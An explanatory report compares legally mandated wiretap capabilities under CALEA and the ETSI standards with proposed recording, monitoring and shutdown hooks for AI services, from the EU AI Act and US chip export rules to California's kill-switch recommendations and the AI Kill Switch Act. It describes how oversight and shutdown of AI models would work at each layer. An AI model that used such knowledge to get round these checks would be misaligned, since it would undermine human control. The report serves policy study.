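# What legally required wiretap capabilities teach about building monitoring and shutdown into AI services

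## How a legally required wiretap works, and what its AI equivalent would be

In lawful interception, a network operator monitors a person's communications for the authorities, under legal authorisation. Since the 1990s, many countries have required telephone and internet companies to build interception capabilities into their networks in advance. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) imposes this requirement in the United States. A mandated capability is a technical function that a company must build and keep ready, even if no one ever uses it.

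Laws and bills now propose comparable functions for AI services: keeping records of use, monitoring customers' use of computing power, and shutting down a model when ordered to. A telephone network and an AI service have different parts, and different companies run them, so a comparison has to start with how each one works.

### One wiretap from start to finish

To listen to a suspect's mobile phone, investigators must first get a warrant from a court or another body named in national law. The warrant can name the target, set the period of the tap and limit what the agency may receive. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, describes the usual sequence in a 2025 specification, but cautions that national procedures differ. The agency sends the warrant to the carrier, which works out which identifiers on its network belong to the target, starts the interception and tells the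 agency that it has done so. The carrier then sends the agency copies of the target's communications until the agency asks it to stop or the warrant expires. It then shuts off the interception and reports that the tap has ended.

*The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by Prevelakis and Spinellis about a Greek phone-tapping scandal, describes how wiretaps work on telephone switches, the computers that connect one line to another, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. When a court order arrives, an operator at the carrier has to enter it in a dialog box in the interception management software. Whenever the target then makes a call, a program in the switch copies the conversation into a second data stream and sends it to a line that the police use. The original stream continues between the two callers, who should notice nothing. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Interception domain Architecture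 for IP networks* (2006) allows any method of copying that neither the sender nor the recipient can detect.

The agency may receive two kinds of material, content and metadata. Content is what the callers say or the text of their messages. Metadata is information about the communication, such as who called whom, when and from where. European standards call metadata "intercept related information", and it includes information about calls that never connected. Under the current standard for mobile networks, which ETSI (2026) published in July, the agency receives content and metadata over separate channels. A request can cover one without the other.

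### Why the functions sit apart

The standards divide this work among separate functions. Administration receives the warrant, holds the list of targets and instructs the rest of the system. Interception happens at the points in the network where equipment can recognise and copy the target's traffic. Delivery converts the copies to a standard format and forwards them to each agency entitled to them.

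ETSI's 2025 design puts these functions in different "trust domains", groups of functions that share one set of security and access rules. The ordinary customer network is one domain. The interception system is another, with further compartments inside it, and information crosses a boundary only through a controlled gateway. The mobile standard adds that the copying point can read from the network equipment, but the equipment must have no way to read from the copying point.

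Much of this protects the target list, which ETSI ranks as the most sensitive information in the system because anyone who obtained it would know whom the authorities were watching. The simplest arrangement is to load the full list onto every interception point, so that each can recognise a target as soon as a phone appears on the network. This is also arguably the riskiest, since a break-in at any point would leak the whole list. A carrier can instead keep the list in the administrative function and have each interception point query it when a phone appears, but the system may miss the first events while it waits for a reply. To avoid that, the carrier must either delay registration for every customer or briefly hold every customer's registration events and delete those of non-targets. ETSI leaves the choice to the carrier and says that no design avoids the trade-off.

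Two agencies may be watching the same person under different warrants and even different laws, and the law often requires that neither can detect the other's tap. The administrative function needs to know which agency is behind each warrant, so ETSI confines that information to the smallest part of the system that still allows the tap to run.

A carrier's own staff can also threaten its interception system. ETSI warned in a 2006 guide that criminal organisations might try to block interception systems or take control of them, and that experience showed the most damaging acts tend to come from corrupt or intimidated insiders. It ranked screening and monitoring staff among the most important safeguards. Compartments help because they limit what one employee can reach, but they require money and staff. The 2025 specification lets a carrier merge compartments if it carries out a thorough security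 analysis and adds explicit protections, so a real network may have fewer compartments than the full design.

### Who can switch it on, and who can check

An activation control is the rule and mechanism that determine who can switch a capability on, and on what authority. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* provision requires a carrier to ensure that interception on its switching premises can be activated only with both a court order or other lawful authorisation and a deliberate act by one of the carrier's own officers or employees. Under this rule, an agency cannot start a tap at the switch by itself.

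An audit log is a record of each use of a capability, kept so that someone can find unauthorised use. The American version is partly a paper trail. The federal rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, tells carriers to keep a secure and accurate record of every interception, "made with or without appropriate authorization". Each entry must include:

- the telephone or circuit number
- the date and time at which the interception began
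- the officer who presented the authorisation, and the person who signed it
- the type of interception
- the employee responsible for overseeing it

That employee signs a certificate that the record is complete. The carrier decides how long it is reasonable to keep the record. Carriers must also give the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, a security plan that covers these duties.

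A signed certificate depends on the reliability of the person who signs it, so automatic logs are useful as a second source of evidence. ETSI's mobile standard requires interception equipment to be able to log every addition, deletion, change or retrieval of an interception task. Logging is on by default, though the carrier can choose which events to log and how long to keep the entries. The network must also be able to store these logs separately from its other logs, to the extent that security requires.

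Ericsson's design also let an auditor compare two lists of taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain that the management software listed the taps that operators had requested, while the switch listed the taps actually running. If a running tap had no matching request, someone had probably started it without permission.

### One request to an AI model

Now suppose a tenant asks a legal advice app to draft a letter to a landlord. The app's maker pays a model developer for access to an AI model, and the developer rents computers from a cloud company. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training, the computation that produces the model, takes much longer.

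The request first reaches the application. Its maker has the tenant's account details and what the tenant typed, and usually adds instructions and perhaps some documents before passing everything on. The maker can keep the conversation, screen it, or close the account, but it sees only its own users.

The prompt next reaches the model developer's service. It comes from a business customer, the app's maker, and the developer may not know who the tenant is. But the developer has the full text of the prompt and of the model's output. Encryption protects both as they cross the internet, but the service has to decrypt the prompt before the model can work on it. The developer can store the text, run automated checks on it, decline to answer, suspend the app's maker as a customer, or withdraw the model from everyone.

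Below the developer is the compute provider, the company that rents out the chips and data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such companies could contribute to AI regulation. It finds that a provider has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. From these, the provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and estimate how much computing the job has used. It could not check finer details, such as the training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. These are judgements of what is feasible, and the paper lists as an open problem how to classify jobs reliably when customers try to evade detection.

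A provider can also restrict or cut off a customer's access to computing power. That would be a very imprecise way to deal with the tenant's letter, because the provider can see a developer's rented machines working but can't ordinarily see a single request among thousands.

The lowest level is the chip, which performs arithmetic on numbers that represent fragments of text. This arithmetic doesn't require identifying the tenant or the subject of the letter. The machine's operator can measure things such as how busy the chip is and how much power it draws. To stop a computation at this level, the operator ordinarily ends the job or turns off the machine.

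These layers often belong to fewer than four companies. A developer may offer its own app, and Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the developer's service may not be needed. The app's maker could run such a model on rented chips, or the tenant could run a small one on a laptop.

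### Hooks that record, watch or stop

An oversight hook is a function built into an AI service or its infrastructure that lets someone record, watch or stop the service's use. A recording hook keeps information for later use. A watching hook examines use as it happens and can raise an alert. A stopping hook refuses a request, suspends a customer or takes a model out of service. Taking a model out of service requires a shutdown capability, which is the technical means to slow, suspend or stop a model already running for customers. Each kind of hook can exist at more than one layer, and its reach varies greatly between layers.

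| Layer | Record | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Keep each user's conversations | Screen what users type | Close a user's account |
| Developer's service | Keep prompts and outputs for each customer | Check requests and answers automatically | Decline a request, suspend a customer, withdraw the model |
| Compute provider | Keep the customer's identity and computing use | Classify jobs as training or inference | End a job, refuse further capacity |
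| Chip | Count activity and power use | Supply those readings to the machine's operator | Halt when the operator ends the job |

Heim and colleagues divide the roles of compute providers slightly differently. Their "record keeping" and "enforcement" correspond to recording and stopping. Their "verification" includes some watching, but it also covers checking who the customer is, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. They add a fourth role, securing models and data against theft, which doesn't involve overseeing anyone's use of the system.

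A wiretap, in these terms, is a watching hook that leaves the call running and whose output the agency may also record. The European interception standards cover copying and delivering communications. A power to cut off a telephone line would be separate.

The other terms carry over to AI with little change. Content is the tenant's prompt and the drafted letter. Metadata would include the account, the time of the request and the length of the text or, for a company that rents out chips, how many a customer rented and for how long. An activation control might be a rule that an employee can open a customer's stored conversations only with a court order and a second employee's approval. The audit log would then show who opened them, when, and under which order. Engineers also call the stored conversations logs, but those record what the customer did rather than how the company, or the authorities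 acting through it, used its access.

### Readable requests and unreadable messages

An ordinary mobile call can be intercepted because the carrier has it in usable form. Encryption protects the radio link between the phone and the base station, as Prevelakis and Spinellis point out, but the call is unencrypted in the middle of the carrier's network, where the switch that copies it is located.

End-to-end encryption takes away this access, because the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. In 2006, ETSI distinguished two cases by who holds the keys. Where the provider supplies the encryption, national law may require it to remove the encryption or hand over the keys. Where users exchange keys without the provider's knowledge, the provider can neither decrypt what they send nor supply the keys, but it can still copy the scrambled packets and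 hand those over.

An AI service is usually one end of the conversation, so the developer's computers must have the request in readable form to answer it. Developers already use that access to refuse some requests. An encrypted messaging service cannot read the messages it carries, so it has no comparable way to refuse them based on their content.

The word "usually" allows for two exceptions. The first is confidential computing, a hardware protection that can keep data unreadable to the cloud operator even during processing, although the model still works on readable text inside the protected area. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use it to prove facts about a job without revealing anything else. The second is running an open-weight model on a personal computer, where the request is readable but no company receives it.

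## How wiretap capability was written into US telephone law

American police could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to the terminal posts for the suspect's line. By the mid-1990s they needed help from a carrier's experts. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit of the law's first decade by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces the law to this change.

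Much of the work of handling a call had moved into the switch. With call forwarding, the switch can redirect a call before it reaches the suspect's line, so a tap there misses it. With speed dialling, the caller presses a short code and the switch looks up the full number, so a device on the line records only the code.

### The FBI's 183 cases

In March 1994 the FBI's director told Congress about an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies. It had found 91 cases in which technical obstacles kept investigators from fully carrying out a court's surveillance order. A month later the FBI presented a list of 183 cases, including the original 91:

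| Obstacle | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity on cellular systems for simultaneous taps | 54 |
| Capturing dialled digits | 33 |
| Speed dialling | 20 |
| Voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Long-distance and business-exchange services | 12 |
| Other | 42 |

The FBI gathered these cases from agencies that had an interest in a new law, and the number of failures doesn't show what share of taps failed. The largest group of cases involved a shortage of capacity, which is a simpler problem than a switch that prevents a tap from picking up a call.

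Federal law already required carriers to give investigators whatever help they needed to carry out a wiretap, but it was unsettled whether carriers also had to design networks that could be tapped. In October 1994, the U.S. Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, which required them to do so.

Congress presented the law as preserving the access police already had. *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2000), an appeals court ruling on how to apply CALEA, quotes the House committee's assurance that police would get "no more and no less access to information" than before. That standard is hard to apply when the network has changed. For example, a landline number usually corresponds to an address but a mobile number doesn't, and lawyers later argued over whether giving police a mobile phone's location would preserve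 their old access or expand it.

### What a carrier must be able to do

Section 103 of the Act requires a carrier to be able to:

- separate a target's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they happen
- give the government the target's "call-identifying information", if it is reasonably available to the carrier, in a way that links it to the right call
- deliver both in a form that the government can send on to a place away from the carrier's premises
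- do all this unobtrusively, protecting both the secrecy of the tap and the privacy of communications that the order doesn't cover

Call-identifying information is a type of metadata. The Act defines it as dialling or signalling information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. The later litigation was largely about how to interpret those four nouns, because American law sets very different conditions for obtaining content and for obtaining metadata.

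Police need a wiretap warrant to listen to a call. As Tatel explains, a judge must find probable cause of a listed crime and also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. If police want only the numbers a suspect dials, they need a "pen register" order, for which an officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. CALEA changed neither standard. But whenever the authorities classed another kind of signal as call-identifying information, they strengthened the case for obtaining it with a pen register order. Congress made an exception for location by barring carriers from disclosing it on pen register authority alone, unless the telephone number itself reveals it.

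Section 104 addresses the lack of capacity, the FBI's most frequent complaint. It requires the Attorney General to publish estimates of how many taps agencies might need to run at once, and carriers must be able to handle that many. A carrier that reports a shortfall counts as compliant until the Attorney General agrees to pay for the expansion.

### What the Act leaves out

CALEA does not let law enforcement require a specific equipment design or forbid a carrier from adopting a new service or feature. It also exempts private networks and "information services", a category that includes stored files, electronic publishing and electronic messaging. The law therefore did not cover e-mail or internet access in 1994, though the FCC extended it to broadband providers in 2005.

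Under CALEA's encryption clause, a carrier has no duty to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Police also can't use the Act to block a new feature, so a carrier could sell encryption to which only its customers held the keys, and the Act would not require it to keep copies of the keys.

### Who switches on a tap

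Section 105 of the Act allows a wiretap to be activated only with lawful authority and a deliberate act by one of the carrier's own staff. Once the tap is running, the delivery rule in section 103 lets police listen from their own offices. In an emergency, the carrier may choose to let police monitor on its premises if there is no other way to carry out the tap.

Section 105 is a single sentence that leaves the details to FCC regulations. It specifies who must act, but not how a carrier should protect the equipment from an intruder. The FCC revisited the section's meaning in 2025.

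### How the industry got to write the standard

The Act requires certain capabilities but does not specify how to engineer them. Under the safe harbour in section 107, a carrier that follows a publicly available standard adopted by an industry association counts as having met the capability requirements. The Attorney General must consult the industry, but the industry can adopt a standard without the Attorney General's approval. A government agency or anyone else who considers the standard deficient can ask the FCC to set requirements by rule. The FCC must then use cost-effective methods, protect communications that no one has authority to intercept, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new services, and allow reasonable time to comply.

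If no standard exists, the carrier still has the duty and must work out its own solution. Section 106 also requires equipment makers to supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

The capability requirements were due to take effect on 25 October 1998, four years after the Act became law, but progress was slow. In April 1996, *Status of CALEA Implementation*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FBI had not finalised its requirements or paid for any modifications. That June, the FBI issued a description of what it wanted. After two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI, the Telecommunications Industry Association published an interim standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997.

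J-STD-025 covers landline, cellular and similar mobile carriers. It defines "intercept access points", the places in a network where the carrier picks up a target's communications or call-identifying information. It also defines separate channels for delivering content and call data. It defines the Act's four nouns in terms of telephone numbers; "origin", for instance, is the caller's number.

Both sides then asked the FCC to change it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted to remove two features. One gave police the location of the antenna tower a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call. The other concerned packet data, in which the network breaks a communication into pieces that each carry an address and part of the message. The group argued that police with only a pen register order would receive the message along with the address. The Justice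 Department and the FBI wanted to add nine capabilities, which became known as the "punch list".

### Six of the nine, then two, then six again

The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept both features the civil-liberties group had opposed and granted six of the FBI's nine requests. Carriers and privacy groups challenged four of the six in court.

| FBI request | What police would receive | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
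|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference call content | Conversation among all parties, including those on hold | Required | Not challenged | Required |
| Hold, join and drop messages | Who is on a conference call at each moment | Required | Sent back | Required |
| Subject's signalling | Use of call forwarding, call waiting and similar features | Required | Sent back | Required |
| Network signalling | Ringing, busy and message-waiting signals | Required | Sent back | Required |
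| Timing information | Time stamps that match call data to content | Required | Not challenged | Required |
| Dialled digit extraction | Digits pressed after a call connects | Required | Sent back | Required |
| Surveillance status | Confirmation that the tap is working on the right subject | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |
| Continuity tone | Warning that the delivery line has failed | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |
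| Feature status | Notice that the subject has changed services | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |

The rules required carriers to send each call-identifying message to the police within eight seconds at least 95% of the time, with a time stamp accurate to 200 milliseconds.

The FCC also had to decide when information was "reasonably available". J-STD-025 limited the term to information present at an access point and used there to process the call. The FBI wanted to include information elsewhere in the network if the carrier could retrieve it without unreasonably affecting calls. The FCC took a middle position, counting information that was present at the access point and that the carrier could supply without unduly burdensome changes to its network, whether or not the switch used it to process the call.

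The FCC accepted the antenna tower used at the start and end of a call as location information. It rejected a New York City police request for a more precise capability, citing privacy.

On 15 August 2000, the appeals court upheld both the tower location rule and the packet rule. It upheld the location rule partly because Congress would have had no reason to restrict location data under pen register orders if location could never be call-identifying information. On the packet rule, the court said that a standard could not change the legal authority police needed, so no carrier had to hand over the content of packets without a proper order.

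The court sent the other four capabilities back to the FCC without deciding whether the Act allowed the agency to require them. Tatel objected that the FCC had not explained its reasoning. It had treated a call-waiting tone as the "origin" of a communication and a busy signal as a "termination", without explaining how those words could cover such signals. It had also overridden the industry's standard without first identifying anything wrong with the standard's definitions. The court considered this omission particularly serious because Congress had given the industry the first chance to write the rules.

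The court was no more persuaded by the FCC's reasoning on cost. The FCC estimated that the punch list would add more than 45% to the cost of the basic standard, but judged this "not so exorbitant" as to rule the additions out. When the court asked what would have been exorbitant, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

#### The digits that might be a bank account number

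The hardest question concerned the digits a caller presses after a call connects. Someone might dial a long-distance company's toll-free number and then enter the number they want to reach. Police with a pen register order wanted that second number. But callers also enter bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers, all of which are content, and the carrier had no technology to distinguish these from phone numbers.

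Carriers suggested three alternatives. Police could obtain a full wiretap warrant, serve a pen register order on the long-distance company, or take the whole voice channel and extract the digits with their own equipment. In 1999 the FCC rejected all three, largely because they would impose legal burdens, costs or delays on police, though it also said that the third would expose the conversation itself. The court found this unsatisfactory, saying that the Act required the FCC to protect privacy and that any privacy protection burdens police to some extent.

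The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) reinstated all four capabilities. It now read "destination" as the party or place the caller was trying to reach, which could cover more than a telephone number. Carriers had to build the function for extracting the disputed digits, but a court would decide, case by case, which kind of order allowed police to use it. If the court found that a pen register order wasn't enough, the carrier had to be able to leave the digits out.

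This answered the court's complaint that the FCC had ignored privacy, but it did not solve the technical problem. When a court allowed extraction under a pen register order, police could still receive account numbers along with telephone numbers. Federal law required them to use any reasonably available technology to avoid recording or decoding the content.

### The $500 million and the real bill

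Congress divided the cost of compliance according to when equipment was installed. For equipment installed on or before 1 January 1995, the government could pay carriers' reasonable costs. If it didn't, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment compliant. However, a carrier could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". If the FCC agreed, the government had to pay the extra cost or treat the carrier as compliant. Congress authorised $500 million in total for fiscal years 1995 to 1998.

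No one knew what the work would cost. RCR Wireless, in *Congress Questions Industry, FBI on Lack of CALEA Progress*, reported that an FBI official couldn't give a congressional subcommittee a figure for the bureau's own requirements. By 1999 the FCC had several estimates:

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular industry association | Basic standard, all carriers | Over $4 billion |
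| Personal communications industry association | Basic standard, local landline carriers | $1.73 billion |
| Personal communications industry association | Basic standard, wireless carriers | $639 million |
| Five equipment makers | Basic standard, expected sales | $916 million |
| Five equipment makers | Punch list, expected sales | $414 million |
| GTE, one carrier | Basic standard, its landline network | Over $400 million |

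The FCC treated the equipment makers' figures as a reasonable guide but accepted that they left out some of the carriers' costs. GTE's estimate suggests that the omitted costs could be large, since the manufacturers expected only $569 million in landline sales nationwide. However, GTE said its network was unusually expensive to convert. The FBI argued that the manufacturers' figures were too high because they reflected list prices, and carriers could get discounts of up to 65%. Each side had a financial reason for its position, and the FCC's order did not establish a full cost.

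Most of the government's money also arrived late. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the fund received about $499.6 million, roughly $397 million of it in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, after the original deadline. The FBI spent most of the fund buying software licences directly from manufacturers, which let carriers install the software free on both old and new switches. It negotiated prices well below the manufacturers' first proposals, but the auditors gave no opinion on whether those prices were reasonable because the FBI's cost information was not enough to judge them.

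By 2001, the Justice Department and the FBI had told the FCC that these agreements covered about 90% of the switches in use. The FCC relied on this when it reinstated the four disputed capabilities. It calculated that even if carriers passed all of the manufacturers' expected sales revenue on to customers, the one-time charge would average about $1.45 per wireless subscriber and $1.20 per landline household. The FCC called this a likely worst case, although the calculation again omitted some carrier costs.

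### Late, and hard to count

A carrier with a software licence still had to install and activate the software before its switch could carry out a wiretap. Some carriers wanted the government to pay for that work too.

In September 1998 the FCC postponed the deadline for the basic requirements to June 2000, because no available technology met even the minimum standard. The FBI then supported further extensions for carriers that shared their upgrade schedules and did not delay work in high-priority areas. About 1,400 carriers asked for extensions to June 2002. That was also the final deadline for the punch list, but 607 carriers filed for another extension, to June 2004.

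Several years after that deadline, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10% to 20% of landline switches. It estimated about 50% for wireless switches installed before 1995 and 90% for newer ones. The auditors couldn't verify these estimates. Carriers didn't have to report which switches complied, and even the FCC didn't know how many carriers existed. Five landline carriers told the auditors that 39% of their older switches and all of their newer ones complied.

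The audit attributed the delay mainly to the slow, contested process of setting standards. It found that the delay had apparently had a limited effect on criminal investigations, since almost 90% of interceptions by then were on wireless systems. Where the software was working, it had greatly reduced the time needed to start a tap.

The government had never gone to court to enforce the Act, even though a judge could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day. One industry representative took this as proof that no carrier's failure had ever made police lose important evidence. Police explained that they often didn't bother to get a court order if they knew a carrier couldn't carry out the tap. The FBI added that it had no one to sue, because carriers with extensions, or with old equipment that the government hadn't paid to upgrade, were not breaking the law.

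### The European division of labour

In Europe, ETSI writes shared technical standards for interception, while each country's law determines who may order a tap and by what procedure. ETSI's standards also leave encryption to national law, whereas CALEA sets one rule for the whole United States. Under CALEA's safe harbour, a carrier that follows an industry standard has met the Act's capability requirements. In Europe, the legal effect of following ETSI's standard depends on national law.

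The two systems still overlap. The FBI took part in ETSI's work because many equipment manufacturers are based outside the United States.

### Four choices in the design

Congress required a carrier employee, rather than the police, to activate any wiretap at the carrier's switch. This safeguard depends on the carrier's staff and systems. Some carriers have hired outside companies to manage interception, which means trusting another organisation with knowledge of who is under surveillance.

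The Act covers telephone carriers and exempts information services. Congress anticipated some changes in services by letting the FCC treat a new service as a telephone carrier if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and if covering it is in the public interest. An FCC official told Congress in 2004 that this provision could create an "irreconcilable tension" with the exemption, because one company might fit both categories.

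Letting the industry set the standards first kept police from dictating network design, but FBI officials complained that their opinion counted as only one vote in the standards groups. They wanted the industry to have to explain why a capability wasn't feasible, instead of the FBI having to explain why police needed it. Representatives of one carrier thought the FBI itself had slowed the work by asking for everything at once.

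The 1995 cut-off protected carriers from having to rebuild existing networks at their own expense. It also let a carrier comply with the law while using an old switch that lacked the required capabilities, until the government paid to upgrade the switch or the carrier replaced it.

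## What AI laws and bills would require

CALEA is a single statute that covers one kind of function in one industry. Its AI counterparts include a European regulation, American export rules, a bill in Congress and a set of recommendations in California. As of early December 2026, most of these were not yet binding. The main exceptions were the European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models and an American licensing rule for advanced chips. Neither Congress nor California had required a shutdown capability.

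### Keeping records: the EU's logging duties

Many of the detailed requirements in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people for credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it is working.

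The Act lists the events to log for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, but not for most other systems. The log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. This is close to the record an American carrier keeps of each wiretap, and it can serve as an audit log because it shows how someone used a surveillance tool. Logs from other high-risk systems mainly describe what the system did.

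Providers, and organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. A national authority can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request, and the Act itself does not require a court order. These rules would probably not cover the tenant's letter to a landlord, because Annex III includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law but not AI that helps a tenant write a letter.

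The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *New Application Dates High Risk AI System Rules*, a notice from the European leasing federation Leaseurope.

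The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie the main chatbots. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. After the EU's governments approved the delay, the news site ComplexDiscovery reported that the office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

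For customers, a withdrawal could feel much like a shutdown, but the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to build a special mechanism for withdrawing them. It comes closer to requiring one for high-risk systems, which the person overseeing them must be able to interrupt with a "stop" button or similar control. That person works for the organisation using the system, not for the authorities, and this duty is also postponed.

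### Watching use: who is renting the chips

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, identifying the customer and estimating the amount of computing involved.

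The proposal's identity checks rested largely on a 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity, and its training reports largely on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule and before any cloud company had to file a training report.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires export licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers could previously use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

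The licensing rule gives data centres a reason to collect some of the same metadata that the 2024 proposal would have required, at least where a customer may be Chinese, though the rule is not itself an oversight hook. An operator can hardly tell whether it needs a licence without knowing who its customers are and how much computing they use. It does not need to read their prompts to find this out.

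### Stopping a model: what California has and hasn't adopted

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before it started training a very large model. That meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version of the model under the developer's control. A company renting out enough computing power to train such a model would also have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

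Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was being used in high-risk settings. A year later, he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains. According to a notice from the Governor of California (2025), the law also created a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and set civil penalties for companies that break it.

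California took three AI safety measures in September 2026, none of which requires a shutdown capability. Newsom signed two of them into law on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits after that. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would add a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

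The third measure is the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. It only required a state agency to report by 16 November on several possible changes to the law, including one that would require a "kill switch", the popular name for a shutdown capability, for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would regularly verify that the switch worked. The kill switch proposal revived an idea from the bill that Newsom had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

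The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports. The company would therefore normally have the first chance to act. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

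Regular verification could spare regulators the uncertainty about compliance that auditors found under CALEA. But its reliability depends on how independent the auditors are. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them.

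These remain recommendations. California's legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Congress could limit how far state laws go. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one sponsor later outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, but had not yet published its text. The original bill's three areas do not include shutdown duties, but California's proposed audit and reporting rules clearly overlap with them.

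### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a shutdown capability is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, when the new Congress meets and unpassed bills expire.

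The bill assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cybersecurity arm. The details below come from the version that Lieu's office published, which is dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

#### Who would have to comply

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

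A partner at the law firm Reed Smith, quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. However, CISA could change both dollar figures, because the bill requires it to update the two definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update, the agency must consider the burden on small businesses, national security, and how developers make their models' trained parameters available.

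#### Four things a company must be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model no longer answers requests
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut down the system

The third capability the bill requires, being able to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as a risk, is more precise than the others but has much wider grounds. The risk can be a serious incident as the bill defines it, or a breach of any law or of the company's own terms of service. It is less clear whether the Secretary could insist on a suspension when no serious incident has happened, because the bill's express power to give orders begins only after one.

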